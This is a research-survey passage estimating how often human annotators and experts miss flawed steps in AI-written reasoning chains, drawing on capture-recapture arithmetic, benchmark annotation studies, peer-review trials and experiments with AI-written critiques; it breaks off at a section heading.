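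Capture-recapture can estimate how many flawed steps two annotators both missed. Ecologists use it to count animals by catching some, marking and releasing them, and checking how many of the next catch are already marked. For reasoning chains, the flawed steps one annotator finds correspond to the marked animals.

Suppose two annotators independently check the same 200 chains, each of which contains at most one error. The first finds 60 errors and the second finds 50, with 40 in common. The first annotator found 40 of the second's 50, or 80%. If that is also the share of all errors the first annotator finds, the total is 60 / 0.8 = 75. The general formula is

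total errors ≈ (found by A × found by B) / found by both = (60 × 50) / 40 = 75

Together they found 60 + 50 − 40 = 70, so about five errors escaped both.

The estimate assumes independence, meaning that an error the second annotator finds is no easier for the first to find than any other error. In practice, some flaws are obvious to almost everyone and others fool most people, so the 40 shared finds probably include too many easy ones. If so, the 80% figure overstates how many of the errors the first annotator finds, and the true total is higher than 75. There could even be another 25 errors that neither annotator can recognise, because their labels would be the same whether or not those errors existed.

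| | Independent annotators | 25 further errors that neither can recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed chains | 75 | 100 |
| Missed by both | 5 | 30 |
| First annotator's miss rate | 20% | 40% |
| Second annotator's miss rate | 33% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.63 | 0.63 |

Neither kappa nor the capture-recapture formula can distinguish the two columns, so the estimate of five missed errors is best treated as a minimum if the annotators had similar training, used the same reference solution, or judged the work of a model that had learned to sound convincing.

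Other problems push the estimate up. If the annotators have complementary strengths, say one is good at algebra and the other at logic, they find fewer of the same errors and the formula gives too high a total. Disagreement about which step is wrong has the same effect. Suppose the annotators named different steps in 10 of the 40 chains that both rejected. A researcher who counts only matching steps has 30 shared errors and estimates a total of 100 instead of 75, although the annotators missed no more errors. One annotator's false alarms also inflate the total, because the other is unlikely to share them.

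Adding a third annotator and taking the majority label helps only when people usually find the error. If three people each independently miss a flaw 30% of the time, the majority misses it 22% of the time. If the flaw is subtle and each person misses it 60% of the time, the majority misses it 65% of the time, and the one person who saw it may be outvoted.

Removing annotators who often disagree with others, as Uesato and colleagues did, carries a similar risk. Most of these annotators are probably careless or confused about the instructions, but one who regularly finds errors that everyone else overlooks will also disagree often.

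### Relabelling as a check

A more direct test is to have people recheck existing labels and count the mistakes. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), researchers manually checked 450 step labels in 150 examples and corrected 46 (10.2%, with a 95% interval of about 8–13%). In *PRO-Step*, the research team labelled 50 chains using the same criteria as an AI labeller and agreed with it on 84% of steps.

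Neither figure measures how often humans miss errors, because both audits appear to concern labels that software produced, and neither separates overlooked errors from false alarms. The 46 corrections could be mostly wrong steps that had been labelled correct, which would make the training data too lenient, or mostly correct steps that had been labelled wrong. The people who corrected the 450 labels also started from the existing ones, so they may have left some mistakes that they would have avoided if they had labelled from scratch.

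Nath and colleagues reviewed the human labels in ToolComp more than once. After they and three trusted annotators had gone through every example, they ran four strong AI models on the questions and rechecked the examples where all four disagreed with the recorded final answer. This second check is an efficient way to find wrong answers but is less useful for finding missed flaws in the steps, because it would rarely flag an example with a mislabelled step and a correct final answer. The main text doesn't report how many labels changed, so the reviews don't provide an error rate.

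### The effect of leaving out disputed chains

Researchers often leave out the chains on which annotators disagree most, so the agreement they report is higher than it would be for the full set. In ProcessBench, the first three experts were unanimous on about 2,240 of the 3,400 chains that Zheng and colleagues kept, or 66%. But Zheng and colleagues had discarded about 30% of the chains, so the experts must have labelled nearly 4,900. Almost none of the discarded chains can have been unanimous, because three matching labels were enough to keep a chain. The experts were therefore unanimous on only about 46% of all the chains they labelled.

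Jacovi and colleagues were more open about their annotators' disagreements. They appear to have calculated alpha before removing any answers, and they released the undecided 18% of answers as a separate set. An answer went into that set if it had at least one step where fewer than three of the five annotators agreed on a label. Longer answers have more steps to disagree about, so the rule removed them more often. The undecided answers averaged 5.1 steps, compared with 3.4 for the rest.

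The remaining labels aren't all reliable, though. When five people answer a yes-or-no question, at least three always agree, so a step passes the test even if annotators split three to two on whether it is logical. Most of the logical steps that failed probably did so because some annotators considered them irrelevant or didn't treat them as logical steps at all.

Discarding disputed chains can also lower evaluators' measured miss rates considerably. Suppose an evaluator misses 10% of the flawed chains that the researchers kept and would have missed 50% of those they discarded. If 30% of all flawed chains were discarded, the evaluator's true miss rate is 22%, but the published rate is 10%. Including the discarded chains wouldn't give an accurate rate either, because their gold labels would be the least reliable. Publishing each annotator's label, as Jacovi and colleagues did, at least lets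 others see how much the result depends on the disputed cases.

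## Do people miss more flaws in longer chains?

A limited search found no experiment that lengthened a reasoning chain while keeping its error the same, so the evidence on length is indirect. The students who looked for planted errors in math solutions read chains of about four to seven steps, and the studies with longer material did not compare lengths.

An experiment on chain length would have to hold the type of error fixed, because people missed omissions about twice as often as contradictions when Park and colleagues planted both. If the long chains in a study happened to contain more omissions, long chains would look harder to check even if length had no effect.

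The closest experiment is in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), which varied the length of a model's explanation across three levels. Participants judged answers and did not search for a faulty step. Longer explanations made them more confident in the answer, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If greater confidence leads people to approve more, longer explanations make them less strict but leave their sensitivity unchanged. For an evaluator with a miss rate of 30% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, a shift that halved the false alarms with the same sensitivity would raise the miss rate to about 44%.

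Comparing the long and short chains that models naturally write doesn't show whether length makes people miss more flaws, because the long chains are wrong more often. *ShorterBetter* (2025) sampled ten solutions to each of 150 problems from two small reasoning models. On problems with both right and wrong solutions, the wrong ones were longer by an average of 5,541 tokens for one model and 5,910 for the other. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) found a difference in the same direction across ten models. A rater who rejected the longer of two solutions without reading either would probably beat chance, so a low miss rate on long chains could come from raters' suspicion of length.

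The missing experiment would be inexpensive. Researchers could plant one error in a chain, pad some copies with correct steps, and randomly assign people to a short or long copy. They would need about 330 independent verdicts at each length to detect a rise in the miss rate from 25% to 35%.

They would also have to vary the position of the error. *First Come First Served* (2022) used a suitable design for code review, with two unrelated bugs in a five-file change. Some reviewers saw one bug in the first file and the other in the last, while the rest saw the two files swapped. Position could well matter in reasoning chains too. According to *Does Order Matter?* (2026), code reviewers tend to give earlier files more attention, and their attention often drops towards the end of a change.

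### How people have labelled long chains

DeltaBench is the largest effort to have people label long chains. He, Li and colleagues (2025) built the dataset from the output of three reasoning models and describe it in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* It contains 1,236 chains on mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. They average 4,418 tokens, or roughly 3,300 words, and the longest has more than 13,000.

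He and colleagues considered step-by-step labelling too difficult for chains this long, so they had GPT-4 group the steps into sections, each covering one sub-task, such as analysing the problem or checking a result. The average chain has 16 sections. For each section, annotators recorded whether it contained an error and, if so, the first wrong step, an explanation and a correction. They also recorded whether the section helped reach the answer and whether the model reconsidered earlier work in it.

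Three people initially annotated each chain, two reviewed it, and five more spot-checked the dataset. The annotators held master's or doctoral degrees in relevant subjects. The work cost about $15 per chain, or around $18,500 in total. The researchers gave some chains to more than one group of annotators to calculate a consistency rate, but their preprint doesn't report the rate. It also doesn't break down human accuracy by chain length or by the position of the error.

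Even with those figures, DeltaBench would be a poor test of ordinary evaluators. The researchers selected chains that automatic checks had marked as likely to be wrong, so annotators had good reason to expect an error in each.

He et al. did break down results by length for AI critics. The critics scored markedly lower on chains of 4,000–7,000 tokens than on chains of 1,000–3,000. Reward models that judged the sections one after another had lower scores overall, but their scores varied less with length. All these models date from early 2025 or before, and the longer chains may also have come from harder problems. The critics also had to list every faulty section, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean they approved more flawed chains.

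Hard material can make errors difficult to locate even in a short chain. In a pilot study for *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), six annotators independently labeled 18 solutions to difficult physics questions. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step, or 64% if a difference of one step was allowed. In the main study, picking steps at random would have matched 15% of the time, which suggests the chains had only about seven steps. Lower agreement on longer chains would therefore be weak evidence that length makes errors harder to locate, unless the problems were equally hard.

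### Keeping track of what depends on what

An evaluator who notices a wrong number at step 60 still has to find where it came from. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) points out that the first visible inconsistency may appear well after the mistake that caused it. A longer chain allows more steps between the two, which should make the mistake harder to locate even when the inconsistency is easy to notice.

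In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which earlier step influenced a later one. They took two models' reasoning on grade-school math problems, deleted one sentence at a time, and had the model rewrite a later "target" sentence. If the target's meaning changed, they counted the deleted sentence as an influence. Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions, each asking which of four earlier sentences had influenced a target. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants agreed, the most common answer was right 40% of the time according to the body of the paper (42% according to its abstract).

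Influence on a model's wording isn't the same as logical support, so this isn't necessarily bad news for anyone trying to trace an error. In one question, the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The natural choice is an earlier sentence that restates the problem, including that distance, but the right answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Deleting the restatement made no difference, presumably because the model could still read the distance in the problem.

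The scores for the two models fit this reading. Participants got 38% right on text from DeepSeek-R1 but only 21% on text from Qwen-3. Guessing would have scored about 25%, so they were probably following a consistent rule that worked better for judging logic than for answering the test's questions.

People can agree on how the steps of a long chain relate as text. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) mapped the links between steps, such as one step being inferred from another or checking it. Four of the researchers labelled 31 chains averaging nearly 70 steps, with two people labelling each chain. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.92 for the links and 0.89 for each step's role. Ordinary evaluators would probably agree less, because these annotators had designed the scheme themselves and a colleague had already divided the chains into steps.

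Users say reasoning chains are hard to check. *When the Chain Breaks* reports a survey, conducted before its interface was designed, that asked nine experienced users of reasoning models about a chain containing errors. Three complained that it was too long or had no summary, and four said they couldn't trace premises to conclusions when the reasoning branched or corrected itself. These complaints are about effort and don't measure how many errors the users missed.

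### A simple model of length

Some effects of length follow from arithmetic. Suppose an evaluator has ten minutes to check a chain of n steps, judges each step separately, and rejects the chain if any step looks wrong. The evaluator has an average of 10/n minutes per step. If they wrongly object to 2% of sound steps, their chance of rejecting a sound chain is 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

An evaluator who wants to avoid so many false alarms has to be stricter about what counts as an error, and will therefore miss more flawed steps. The last two columns of the table show this effect, assuming a 30% chance of missing a flawed step in the five-step chain and the same sensitivity (d′) at every length.

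| Steps | Time per step | Sound chains rejected at 2% per step | Per-step false-alarm rate that keeps this at 9.6% | Resulting chance of missing a flawed step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 120 seconds | 9.6% | 2% | 30% |
| 20 | 30 seconds | 33% | 0.5% | 50% |
| 100 | 6 seconds | 87% | 0.1% | 70% |

The misses in the last column come from strictness alone, since the evaluator isn't tired and judges each step as well in the long chain as in the short one. Less time per step would presumably cause more misses.

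If the evaluator keeps the 2% false-alarm rate per step instead, the miss rate falls as chains get longer. A five-step chain with one flaw is accepted when the evaluator misses the flaw and accepts the other four steps, which happens 28% of the time. For a 100-step chain the figure is 4%, because the evaluator nearly always objects to something. The evaluator nevertheless gets worse at telling flawed chains from sound ones, with d′ dropping from about 1.9 to 0.6. Yeadon and colleagues note that false alarms build up in the same way when AI monitors judge one step at a time.

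Long chains can also contain more flaws, which gives the evaluator more chances to reject them. If a chain has k independent flaws and the evaluator misses each with probability m, the evaluator misses all of them with probability mᵏ. At the miss rates in the table, and ignoring false alarms, an evaluator would miss the only flaw in a 20-step chain 50% of the time, but would miss all five flaws in a 100-step chain only 17% of the time. The chance of catching the first flaw, however, would fall from 50% to 30%. Length would therefore appear to help in a study that scored detection of any flaw, and to hurt in one that scored localization of the earliest error.

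Some of the model's assumptions are unrealistic. Flaws are often not independent. For example, a misread quantity can produce five wrong steps that all look reasonable to an evaluator who misreads the problem the same way. The chance of missing all five then stays close to m. Evaluators also don't judge steps in isolation. They may skim routine arithmetic or work out the answer first, which would weaken the link between length and false alarms.

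The effect of time is uncertain too. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), the time people spent checking claims was almost uncorrelated with their accuracy (r = 0.099). Levy and colleagues found no relation either. But people tend to spend longer on harder items, which could hide a benefit of extra time, so neither result shows that an evaluator could do as well with six seconds per step as with two minutes.

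### Does attention fade?

Norman Mackworth studied a related problem in his 1948 experiments. People watched a pointer move around a clock face for two hours and reported the occasional double jump. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. Later researchers found similar declines in many other monitoring tasks, especially when signals were rare and hard to see.

An error in a long chain can also be rare and hard to see. But the people watching the clock had to respond to a brief event at a pace they couldn't control, while an evaluator can stop, go back and recalculate. The comparison suggests a reason to expect more misses late in a chain or shift, but it can't be used to estimate how many.

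Levy and colleagues checked for fatigue in their test, which took about an hour. Participants sped up from about 81 seconds per question to 43, while their accuracy stayed about the same. This is only weak evidence against fatigue, because their accuracy was so close to chance that it had little room to fall. To limit the mental load, the researchers used only targets within the first 20 sentences of a chain, so the test provides little evidence about attention within a single very long chain.

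### Steps that the model takes back

In a short solution, an early error usually matters because later steps build on it. But reasoning models often try an approach, detect a problem and start again. Lee and colleagues collected 1,260 chains from five models, and used other AI models to map the links between steps and to judge whether steps in the math and science chains were valid. For the reasoning models' chains, they then checked whether each error fed into a final answer.

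| What happened to the error | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Not used to derive a final answer | 79.6% |
| Fed into a correct answer | 6.0% |
| Fed into a wrong answer | 14.4% |

Some of these errors may not be real. When the researchers checked 153 of the judge's error labels by hand, they clearly agreed with 61%, somewhat agreed with 19% and rejected 20%. They didn't report a similar check for errors the judge missed. The exact percentages are uncertain, but the labels would have to be badly skewed to overturn the finding that most errors have no later effect.

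The miss rate depends heavily on what counts as a flaw. An evaluator who caught every error that contributed to a wrong answer, and no others, would have a miss rate of zero if only those errors counted but about 86% if all errors did. The earliest-error rule causes a similar problem, because the first false statement in a long chain may be one that the model soon dropped. An evaluator who skips it and names the step that made the answer wrong has found the more useful error but is marked wrong on location.

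This point caused the most disagreement when Yeadon and colleagues' pilot annotators discussed their labels, so the researchers had to settle it before their main study. They decided that trying an approach and abandoning it isn't an error, but making a false claim along the way is. Under that rule, annotators raise many objections that don't matter to someone who only needs to know whether to trust the answer.

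Evaluators can't simply skip the steps a model withdraws, because the withdrawal may be the mistake. In one of the texts that Levy and colleagues used, the model correctly works out that a 150% increase makes a house worth 2.5 times its original value, then writes "Wait, no." By the AI judge's labels in *ReasoningFlow*, 64% of the steps that a model explicitly corrected were already right, compared with 84% of the replacements.

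A model's own comments on its steps can help an evaluator decide where to look first, but only a little. Lee and colleagues found that steps were right 46% of the time when the model later commented on them negatively and 78% when it commented positively. An evaluator who checked only the steps with negative comments would spend nearly half their effort on correct steps and miss the 22% of positively reviewed steps that were wrong.

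## Do experts miss fewer flaws than non-experts?

No experiment seems to have had experts and non-experts check the same flawed reasoning chains. Most studies tested one kind of expert on one kind of material, and the criteria for expertise differed between studies.

An expert may know the subject. A cardiologist can notice a dangerous dose that a programmer would accept. Checking is a separate skill that comes with practice. An auditor who knows little about an industry may still recalculate every total, because totals have been wrong before. Some people can also solve the problem unaided and so can reject a wrong answer without reading the reasoning, like the evaluator who worked out the change from the 50-euro note and rejected chain A.

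These abilities often go together, but not always. A good physician may never have checked an argument line by line. Someone who can solve a problem may skim the reasoning once the answer matches, and so approve a chain like B.

### Experts judging answers in their own field

In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) collected expert judgements on long answers about medicine, law, science, mathematics, programming and Lojban, an invented language with grammar that software can check. They chose people for their knowledge of the subject and did not vary the level of expertise, so the results show how well experts did but not how much their expertise helped.

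The annotation method differed between fields. Two clinicians answered each of 319 medical exam questions and assessed GPT-4's long answer. They could search online and spent a median of 29 minutes per question. For law, surgery and Lojban, two or three reviewers checked every sentence of each AI-written argument. Two programmers judged each short program and, if they rejected it, had to supply a test that it failed.

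Recchia and colleagues then measured a human baseline against these labels, usually with new experts. For the programs, they used the second annotator's verdicts instead. The table gives the miss rate followed by the false-alarm rate for people and for two AI models from early 2025.

| Material | Experts | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o3-mini | Expert described the same error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical answers | 56% / 8% | 21% / 5% | 22% / 0% | 34% |
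| Legal sentences | 18% / 4% | 14% / 8% | 52% / 8% | 59% |
| Lojban sentences | 13% / 1% | 8% / 30% | 10% / 33% | 87% |
| Surgical sentences | 10% / 9% | 17% / 11% | 15% / 6% | 85% |
| Programs | 2% / 1% | 7% / 19% | 2% / 4% | not measured |
| Arguments about programs | 8% / 7% | 10% / 22% | 13% / 4% | 60% |

The surgical baseline is a majority vote of three clinicians and includes only 39 flawed sentences. The sentence-level figures also leave out the 16–20% of sentences on which the original reviewers disagreed, so they probably overstate how well both people and models perform. The last column depends on an AI model's judgement of whether two descriptions matched.

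Both models in the table missed a smaller share of the flawed Lojban sentences than the human expert did. Recchia and colleagues describe Lojban as the one dataset on which every model fell well below the expert, which is true of overall accuracy. The two models were less accurate overall because they rejected about a third of the sound sentences. The expert's sensitivity (d′) was about 3.4, compared with 1.9 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

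The paper also reports "expert baselines" for naming the first error in science and mathematics solutions, but these come from an AI model that was given both the correct and the flawed solution. Even with that help, the model's choice of first error matched the human experts' choice in only 74% of the science solutions.

### Why the clinicians missed so many

The medical questions were unusually hard. Recchia and colleagues chose them so that 80% were ones GPT-4 had answered incorrectly, and the clinicians who annotated them chose the official answer only 51–59% of the time. The researchers excluded 97 questions on which neither annotator had agreed with the official answer. On the remaining 222, the baseline clinicians approved 56% of the wrong answers (95% interval 48–63%).

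Their published scores suggest that catching a wrong answer depended largely on knowing the right one. The baseline clinicians chose the official answer on about 119 of 222 questions (53.6%). They approved 57 of the AI's 62 right answers, which leaves about 62 questions where they chose the official answer and the AI did not. The AI got 160 questions wrong in total, and the clinicians rejected its answer on 71 of them. If the figures cover the same judgements, the clinicians chose the right answer in almost nine out of ten of those rejections. Picking at random from the other four options would have produced the right answer in one out of four.

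These clinicians seem to have rarely rejected an answer only because of a bad step. When they could not solve the problem, they mostly accepted the AI's solution, either because it persuaded them or because they would have made the same mistake. Some of their misses may not be mistakes, since the questions follow US practice and many of the annotating clinicians trained in the UK.

A warning about the AI's accuracy may have helped one clinician. For the last 170 questions, Recchia and colleagues told the annotating clinicians that the AI was right only 20% of the time. The clinician who annotated every question then agreed with the AI on 58% of questions, down from 69%. The other clinicians' agreement rate stayed at 54%. This is weak evidence either way, because the questions before and after the warning were different.

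The programmers had an easier way to check because they could run the programs, which can expose bugs that an AI overlooks. GPT-4 had inserted the bugs in their faulty programs and then failed to find them, yet the programmers missed only 2% of these programs.

The programmers did much worse on explanations that reached the right verdict by bad reasoning. For most of the 314 explanations in this set, only one of the two programmers reported a flaw, so on average a programmer missed at least a quarter of the flaws that either reported. Some of those flaws may have been too minor to count. In one published example, the programmer called an explanation "somewhat correct" but wanted it more specific.

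Experts in the same field can also object to different sentences. In surgery, one reviewer accepted about 29% of the sentences the other objected to, calculated from the published counts. For Lojban, the figure was about 12%. These percentages mix missed errors with false alarms, because a reviewer who objects alone may be wrong.

### Specialists who grade proofs

Grading a proof requires judging its reasoning, not only its final answer. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had 13 judges mark more than 5,000 AI-written proofs as correct or incorrect. The judges had competed at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, or reached the last stages of selection for it, so they were good at solving such problems. They also had official solutions where these existed. The study did not compare them with weaker mathematicians.

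Two judges independently graded about 10% of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. To estimate how often a single judge was wrong, Dekoninck and colleagues assumed that every judge errs with the same probability p and that errors are independent. Two judges then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

This gives p = 5%. With about 500 proofs graded twice, sampling error alone allows anything from about 4% to 7%.

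An error rate of 5% does not mean a miss rate of 5%, because the 5% covers all proofs, including the sound ones. Dekoninck and colleagues found that most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error. Suppose every disagreement arose that way. About 57% of the proofs were flawed, so the miss rate m would satisfy

0.096 = 0.57 × 2m(1 − m)

which gives m ≈ 9%. If judges also raised some false alarms, the same disagreement rate would imply a lower miss rate.

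As with step labels, judges who miss the same flaw are counted as agreeing, so they probably look more accurate than they were. For much of the project, the judges also saw an AI-written list of possible problems with each proof, and they could decline proofs that they found too convoluted. The 5% is a reasonable estimate of how consistent this grading system was, but not of how often an unaided mathematician would make a mistake.

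Professional mathematicians do not always agree on what counts as a flaw. *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues, 2013) reports that 109 research-active mathematicians disagreed substantially about whether a short argument in undergraduate calculus was a valid proof. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. Those who rejected it were more confident, perhaps because they had found a particular gap, while the others had only failed to find one.

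The evaluators in this study differed in their branch of mathematics, which the researchers could observe but not assign. All of them presumably knew enough calculus to follow the argument. If such experts disagree about the standard of proof, a study that scores their verdicts as misses or false alarms partly measures whether they share the researchers' standard.

However, disagreement on that scale may be unusual. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. The mathematicians disagreed about a visual argument and one that relied on a computer, but there was a strong consensus on typical proofs.

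### Reviewers trained to look for errors

Medical journals have run larger tests with errors planted in manuscripts written by people. In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers*, Godlee and colleagues (1998) added weaknesses to a paper that a journal had already accepted and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the added weaknesses.

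The researchers randomly varied whether reviewers knew who had written the paper and whether they had to sign their reports. Neither change significantly affected the number of weaknesses they found. One group did not know it was in a study, and it did no worse than a comparable group that knew. This offers some reassurance about experiments whose participants know they are being tested, although reviewers expect to find faults in any manuscript.

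In a later trial, *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) randomly assigned a medical journal's reviewers to a training workshop, a self-taught training package or no training. They sent each reviewer up to three papers. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of academic publishing, each paper contained nine major and five minor planted errors, and between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each one.

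| Paper | Major errors found, out of nine | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| First, before training | 2.58 | 71% |
| Second | 2.71 | 70% |
| Third | 3.0 | 67% |

These averages combine trained and untrained reviewers. Both trained groups found more major errors than the untrained group shortly after training, but not six months later, according to a summary from ASAPbio, an organization that promotes open peer review. Trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection. Every paper contained planted errors, so the trial can't show whether training improved reviewers' judgement or mainly made them stricter.

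The 71% refers to individual errors, not approved papers. Reviewers who did not reject the paper found fewer errors than those who did, so stopping after one fatal problem doesn't explain the low counts well, although some reviewers may have done this, as OpenAI's code reviewers may have. Reviewers most often reported biased randomization, meaning that the researchers in the fictional trial had not assigned patients to treatments fairly. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others.

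Some reviewers were evidently better than others, or at least more thorough. The number of major errors each reviewer found in the first paper had a standard deviation of 1.9. If all reviewers had been equally good, chance would have produced no more than about 1.4. The extra variation is what we would expect if reviewers' individual detection rates typically differed from the 29% average by about 16 percentage points.

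Editors would miss fewer errors if they could identify the better reviewers in advance, but reviewers' credentials are a poor guide. Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, compared the backgrounds of 306 reviewers with editors' ratings of 2,856 of their reviews. Academic rank and formal training in statistics or critical appraisal did not predict better ratings. However, *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* cites data in which a background in statistics or epidemiology did. Editors' ratings are also an indirect measure of how well reviewers catch errors, because an editor who overlooks an error won't mark a reviewer down for missing it.

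The practical alternative to credentials is for developers to test evaluators on chains with known errors and keep those who do well. Several projects that collected step labels screened people in roughly this way.

### Seeing the error and leaving it in place

An expert who finds a flaw may still defer to the AI. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this with 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student exercise with five answers, a list of which answers were right, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. The researchers told some teachers that the grade came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI system.

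The grade the teachers saw was always 5, which was three points off. The fair grade was 8 in the harsh version, where four of the five answers were right, and 2 in the lenient version, where only one was right. The teachers then gave their own grade, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one.

| Suggested grade | Average distance, colleague's label | Average distance, AI label |
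|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.39 | 1.59 |
| Too lenient | 1.94 | 1.82 |

The paper's headline figure, a 22% larger distance under the AI label, applies only to harsh grades. It comes from a regression that adjusts for the teachers' subject, county and background, and its interval runs from about 7% to 36%. The raw averages differ by 14%. Random assignment normally makes such an adjustment less important, so the gap between the two estimates makes the size of the effect less certain than its direction. For lenient grades, the label made no significant difference.

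Despite the paper's title, this experiment tested whether teachers corrected a grade, not whether they could find a faulty step. The list already showed which answers were wrong, so teachers could work out the fair grade without knowing the subject. Because every participant was a teacher, the study can't show whether teachers defer to AI more or less than other people. It does show that experts can leave an error partly uncorrected even when they have the information they need to fix it.

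Teachers with more experience or education were not clearly less affected by the AI label. Its effect did not vary significantly with years of teaching. The effect was significant among teachers with a master's or doctoral degree and small among those with only a bachelor's degree, but Goulas and colleagues warn that the differences between subgroups are uncertain.

The paper attributes most of the effect on harsh grades to the AI's perceived ability. That explanation is tentative, because teachers gave their opinions of the grader after choosing a grade. It also fits poorly with the paper's finding that teachers rated the human grader as more able in both versions.

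In interviews reported in *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof*, nine mathematicians judged identical arguments differently depending on whether they were told the author was a mathematician or a student. This may be sensible if a professional's skipped step is more likely to be correct than a student's. It is riskier with AI-written work, which can read like a professional's but be less reliable.

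### Would better experts solve the problem?

Better experts would probably help most on problems that ordinary evaluators can't solve. They should matter less for mechanical tasks such as sorting words, where annotators without special knowledge agreed almost perfectly on the first mistake. General experience isn't enough without the relevant knowledge, which some of McAleese and colleagues' experienced programmers lacked.

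The experts who did best also had good ways to check their verdicts. The programmers ran tests, and the olympiad judges could often compare a proof with an official solution. The clinicians could look things up, but they had no direct way to confirm that an answer was wrong. Giving experts a reliable check may matter as much as finding better experts, although no study separated the two effects.

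Checking time limits how far a developer can rely on experts. A clinician who spent 29 minutes on each answer would need about 20 working years to check 75,000 answers, the number of solutions in PRM800K. If the clinician missed wrong answers at the rate seen on the hardest medical questions, they would still approve more than half of them.

The figures below show why we can't estimate the benefit of expertise by subtracting an expert miss rate from a non-expert one.

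| Material | Expert misses | Less expert misses | Some differences between the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | 2% (Recchia and colleagues) | 30% (Wen and colleagues, before RLHF) | Inserted bugs and a required test, against natural bugs and a ten-minute limit |
| Mathematics | Up to about 9% (Dekoninck and colleagues) | 18–29% (Zhou and colleagues, plain text) | Olympiad-level proofs with AI notes, against grade-school problems without them |
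| Long written material | 56% (Recchia and colleagues) | 41–47% (Wen and colleagues, before RLHF) | Medical questions chosen for difficulty, against questions about a story |
| Planted errors in text | About 70% of major errors (Schroter and colleagues) | 31–61% of flawed chains (Park and colleagues) | Free-text review of a whole paper, against a yes-or-no question about a short chain |

Experts missed 28 fewer per 100 faulty programs than non-experts, but at least nine more per 100 wrong answers about long material. Neither difference shows the effect of expertise alone, because experts usually get harder material, which raises their miss rates, and often get better tools or more time, which lowers them. A fair comparison would give both groups the same mix of flawed and sound reasoning chains, with the same tools and time limit.

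## Do AI-written critiques help people find flaws?

Developers who can't hire enough experts can give ordinary evaluators AI-written critiques instead. In McAleese and colleagues' tests with code, critiques made people's reviews more complete but didn't reliably improve their verdicts.

In an earlier OpenAI experiment, Saunders and colleagues tested critiques of summaries. Evaluators read a passage of roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words, a question about one aspect of it, and a summary that answered the question. In one example, the summary of a story's setting described a medieval kingdom but left out that the kingdom was in the video game Minecraft.

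Each question had three summaries. The model wrote one, and a contractor wrote the other two, an honest one and a misleading one with a flaw meant to be hard to spot. Six evaluators worked on each question, one for each summary with critiques and one for each summary without. None had read the passage before. They listed as many problems as they could find, without a time limit.

Aided evaluators also saw up to eight critiques, sorted by the model's estimate of their helpfulness, and could copy one into their list with a click. The same model wrote both the critiques and the first summary, so it may have had the same blind spots in both tasks.

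### Natural flaws and deliberate ones

With critiques, evaluators listed about 50% more problems in both the model's summaries and the honest human ones. They listed at least one problem in 78% of the model's summaries, up from 54% without critiques, and their average rating of those summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Nobody had established which of these summaries were flawed, so the experiment gives no miss rate for natural errors. If every objection was justified, unaided evaluators found nothing wrong with at least 31% of the flawed summaries. But Saunders and colleagues describe some of the objections made with critiques as nit-picky, and minor problems increased more than major and critical ones.

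We can calculate a miss rate for the misleading summaries because their writers recorded the intended flaw. Evaluators found it 27% of the time without critiques and 45% of the time with them, so they missed it 73% and 55% of the time. The 95% interval for the 18-point improvement is roughly 4 to 32 points. The paper reports a 50% relative improvement, but going from 27% to 45% is a 67% increase.

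The writers of the misleading summaries also judged whether each objection was valid. They accepted 73% of the objections evaluators made without critiques and 71% of those made with them, so the critiques apparently didn't lead evaluators to accept bad objections more readily. But evaluators with critiques made more objections, so the number of invalid ones rose from about 23 to 39 per 100 summaries, based on the published figures. All these summaries contained a flaw, so the experiment can't show how often a critique would make someone reject a sound summary.

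### How much was copying?

Aided evaluators listed about 50% more problems than unaided evaluators, but the number they copied from the model was about equal to the unaided total. Roughly two-thirds of the problems they listed were therefore copied, and they wrote about half as many objections of their own as they would have without help. They edited only 15% of the critiques they copied. Some of the drop in their own objections is harmless, because they didn't need to write down problems that were already on the list.

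Evaluators also listed more problems when the model supplied more critiques. In an earlier round, they listed an average of 0.74 problems with no critiques, 1.06 with four and 1.31 with eight, and took about six minutes in each case. However, longer lists don't necessarily lead to better verdicts.

Saunders and colleagues first tested whether critiques improved people's verdicts by asking them to compare summaries. They used the combined judgement of five unaided people as the gold label. Critiques written by people improved accuracy, while those written by the model gave a small gain that could have been chance. The gold label may have hidden some of the benefit, because if a critique revealed a flaw that all five had missed, the aided evaluator's better verdict would have counted as a mistake.

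### Three ways a critique can change a verdict

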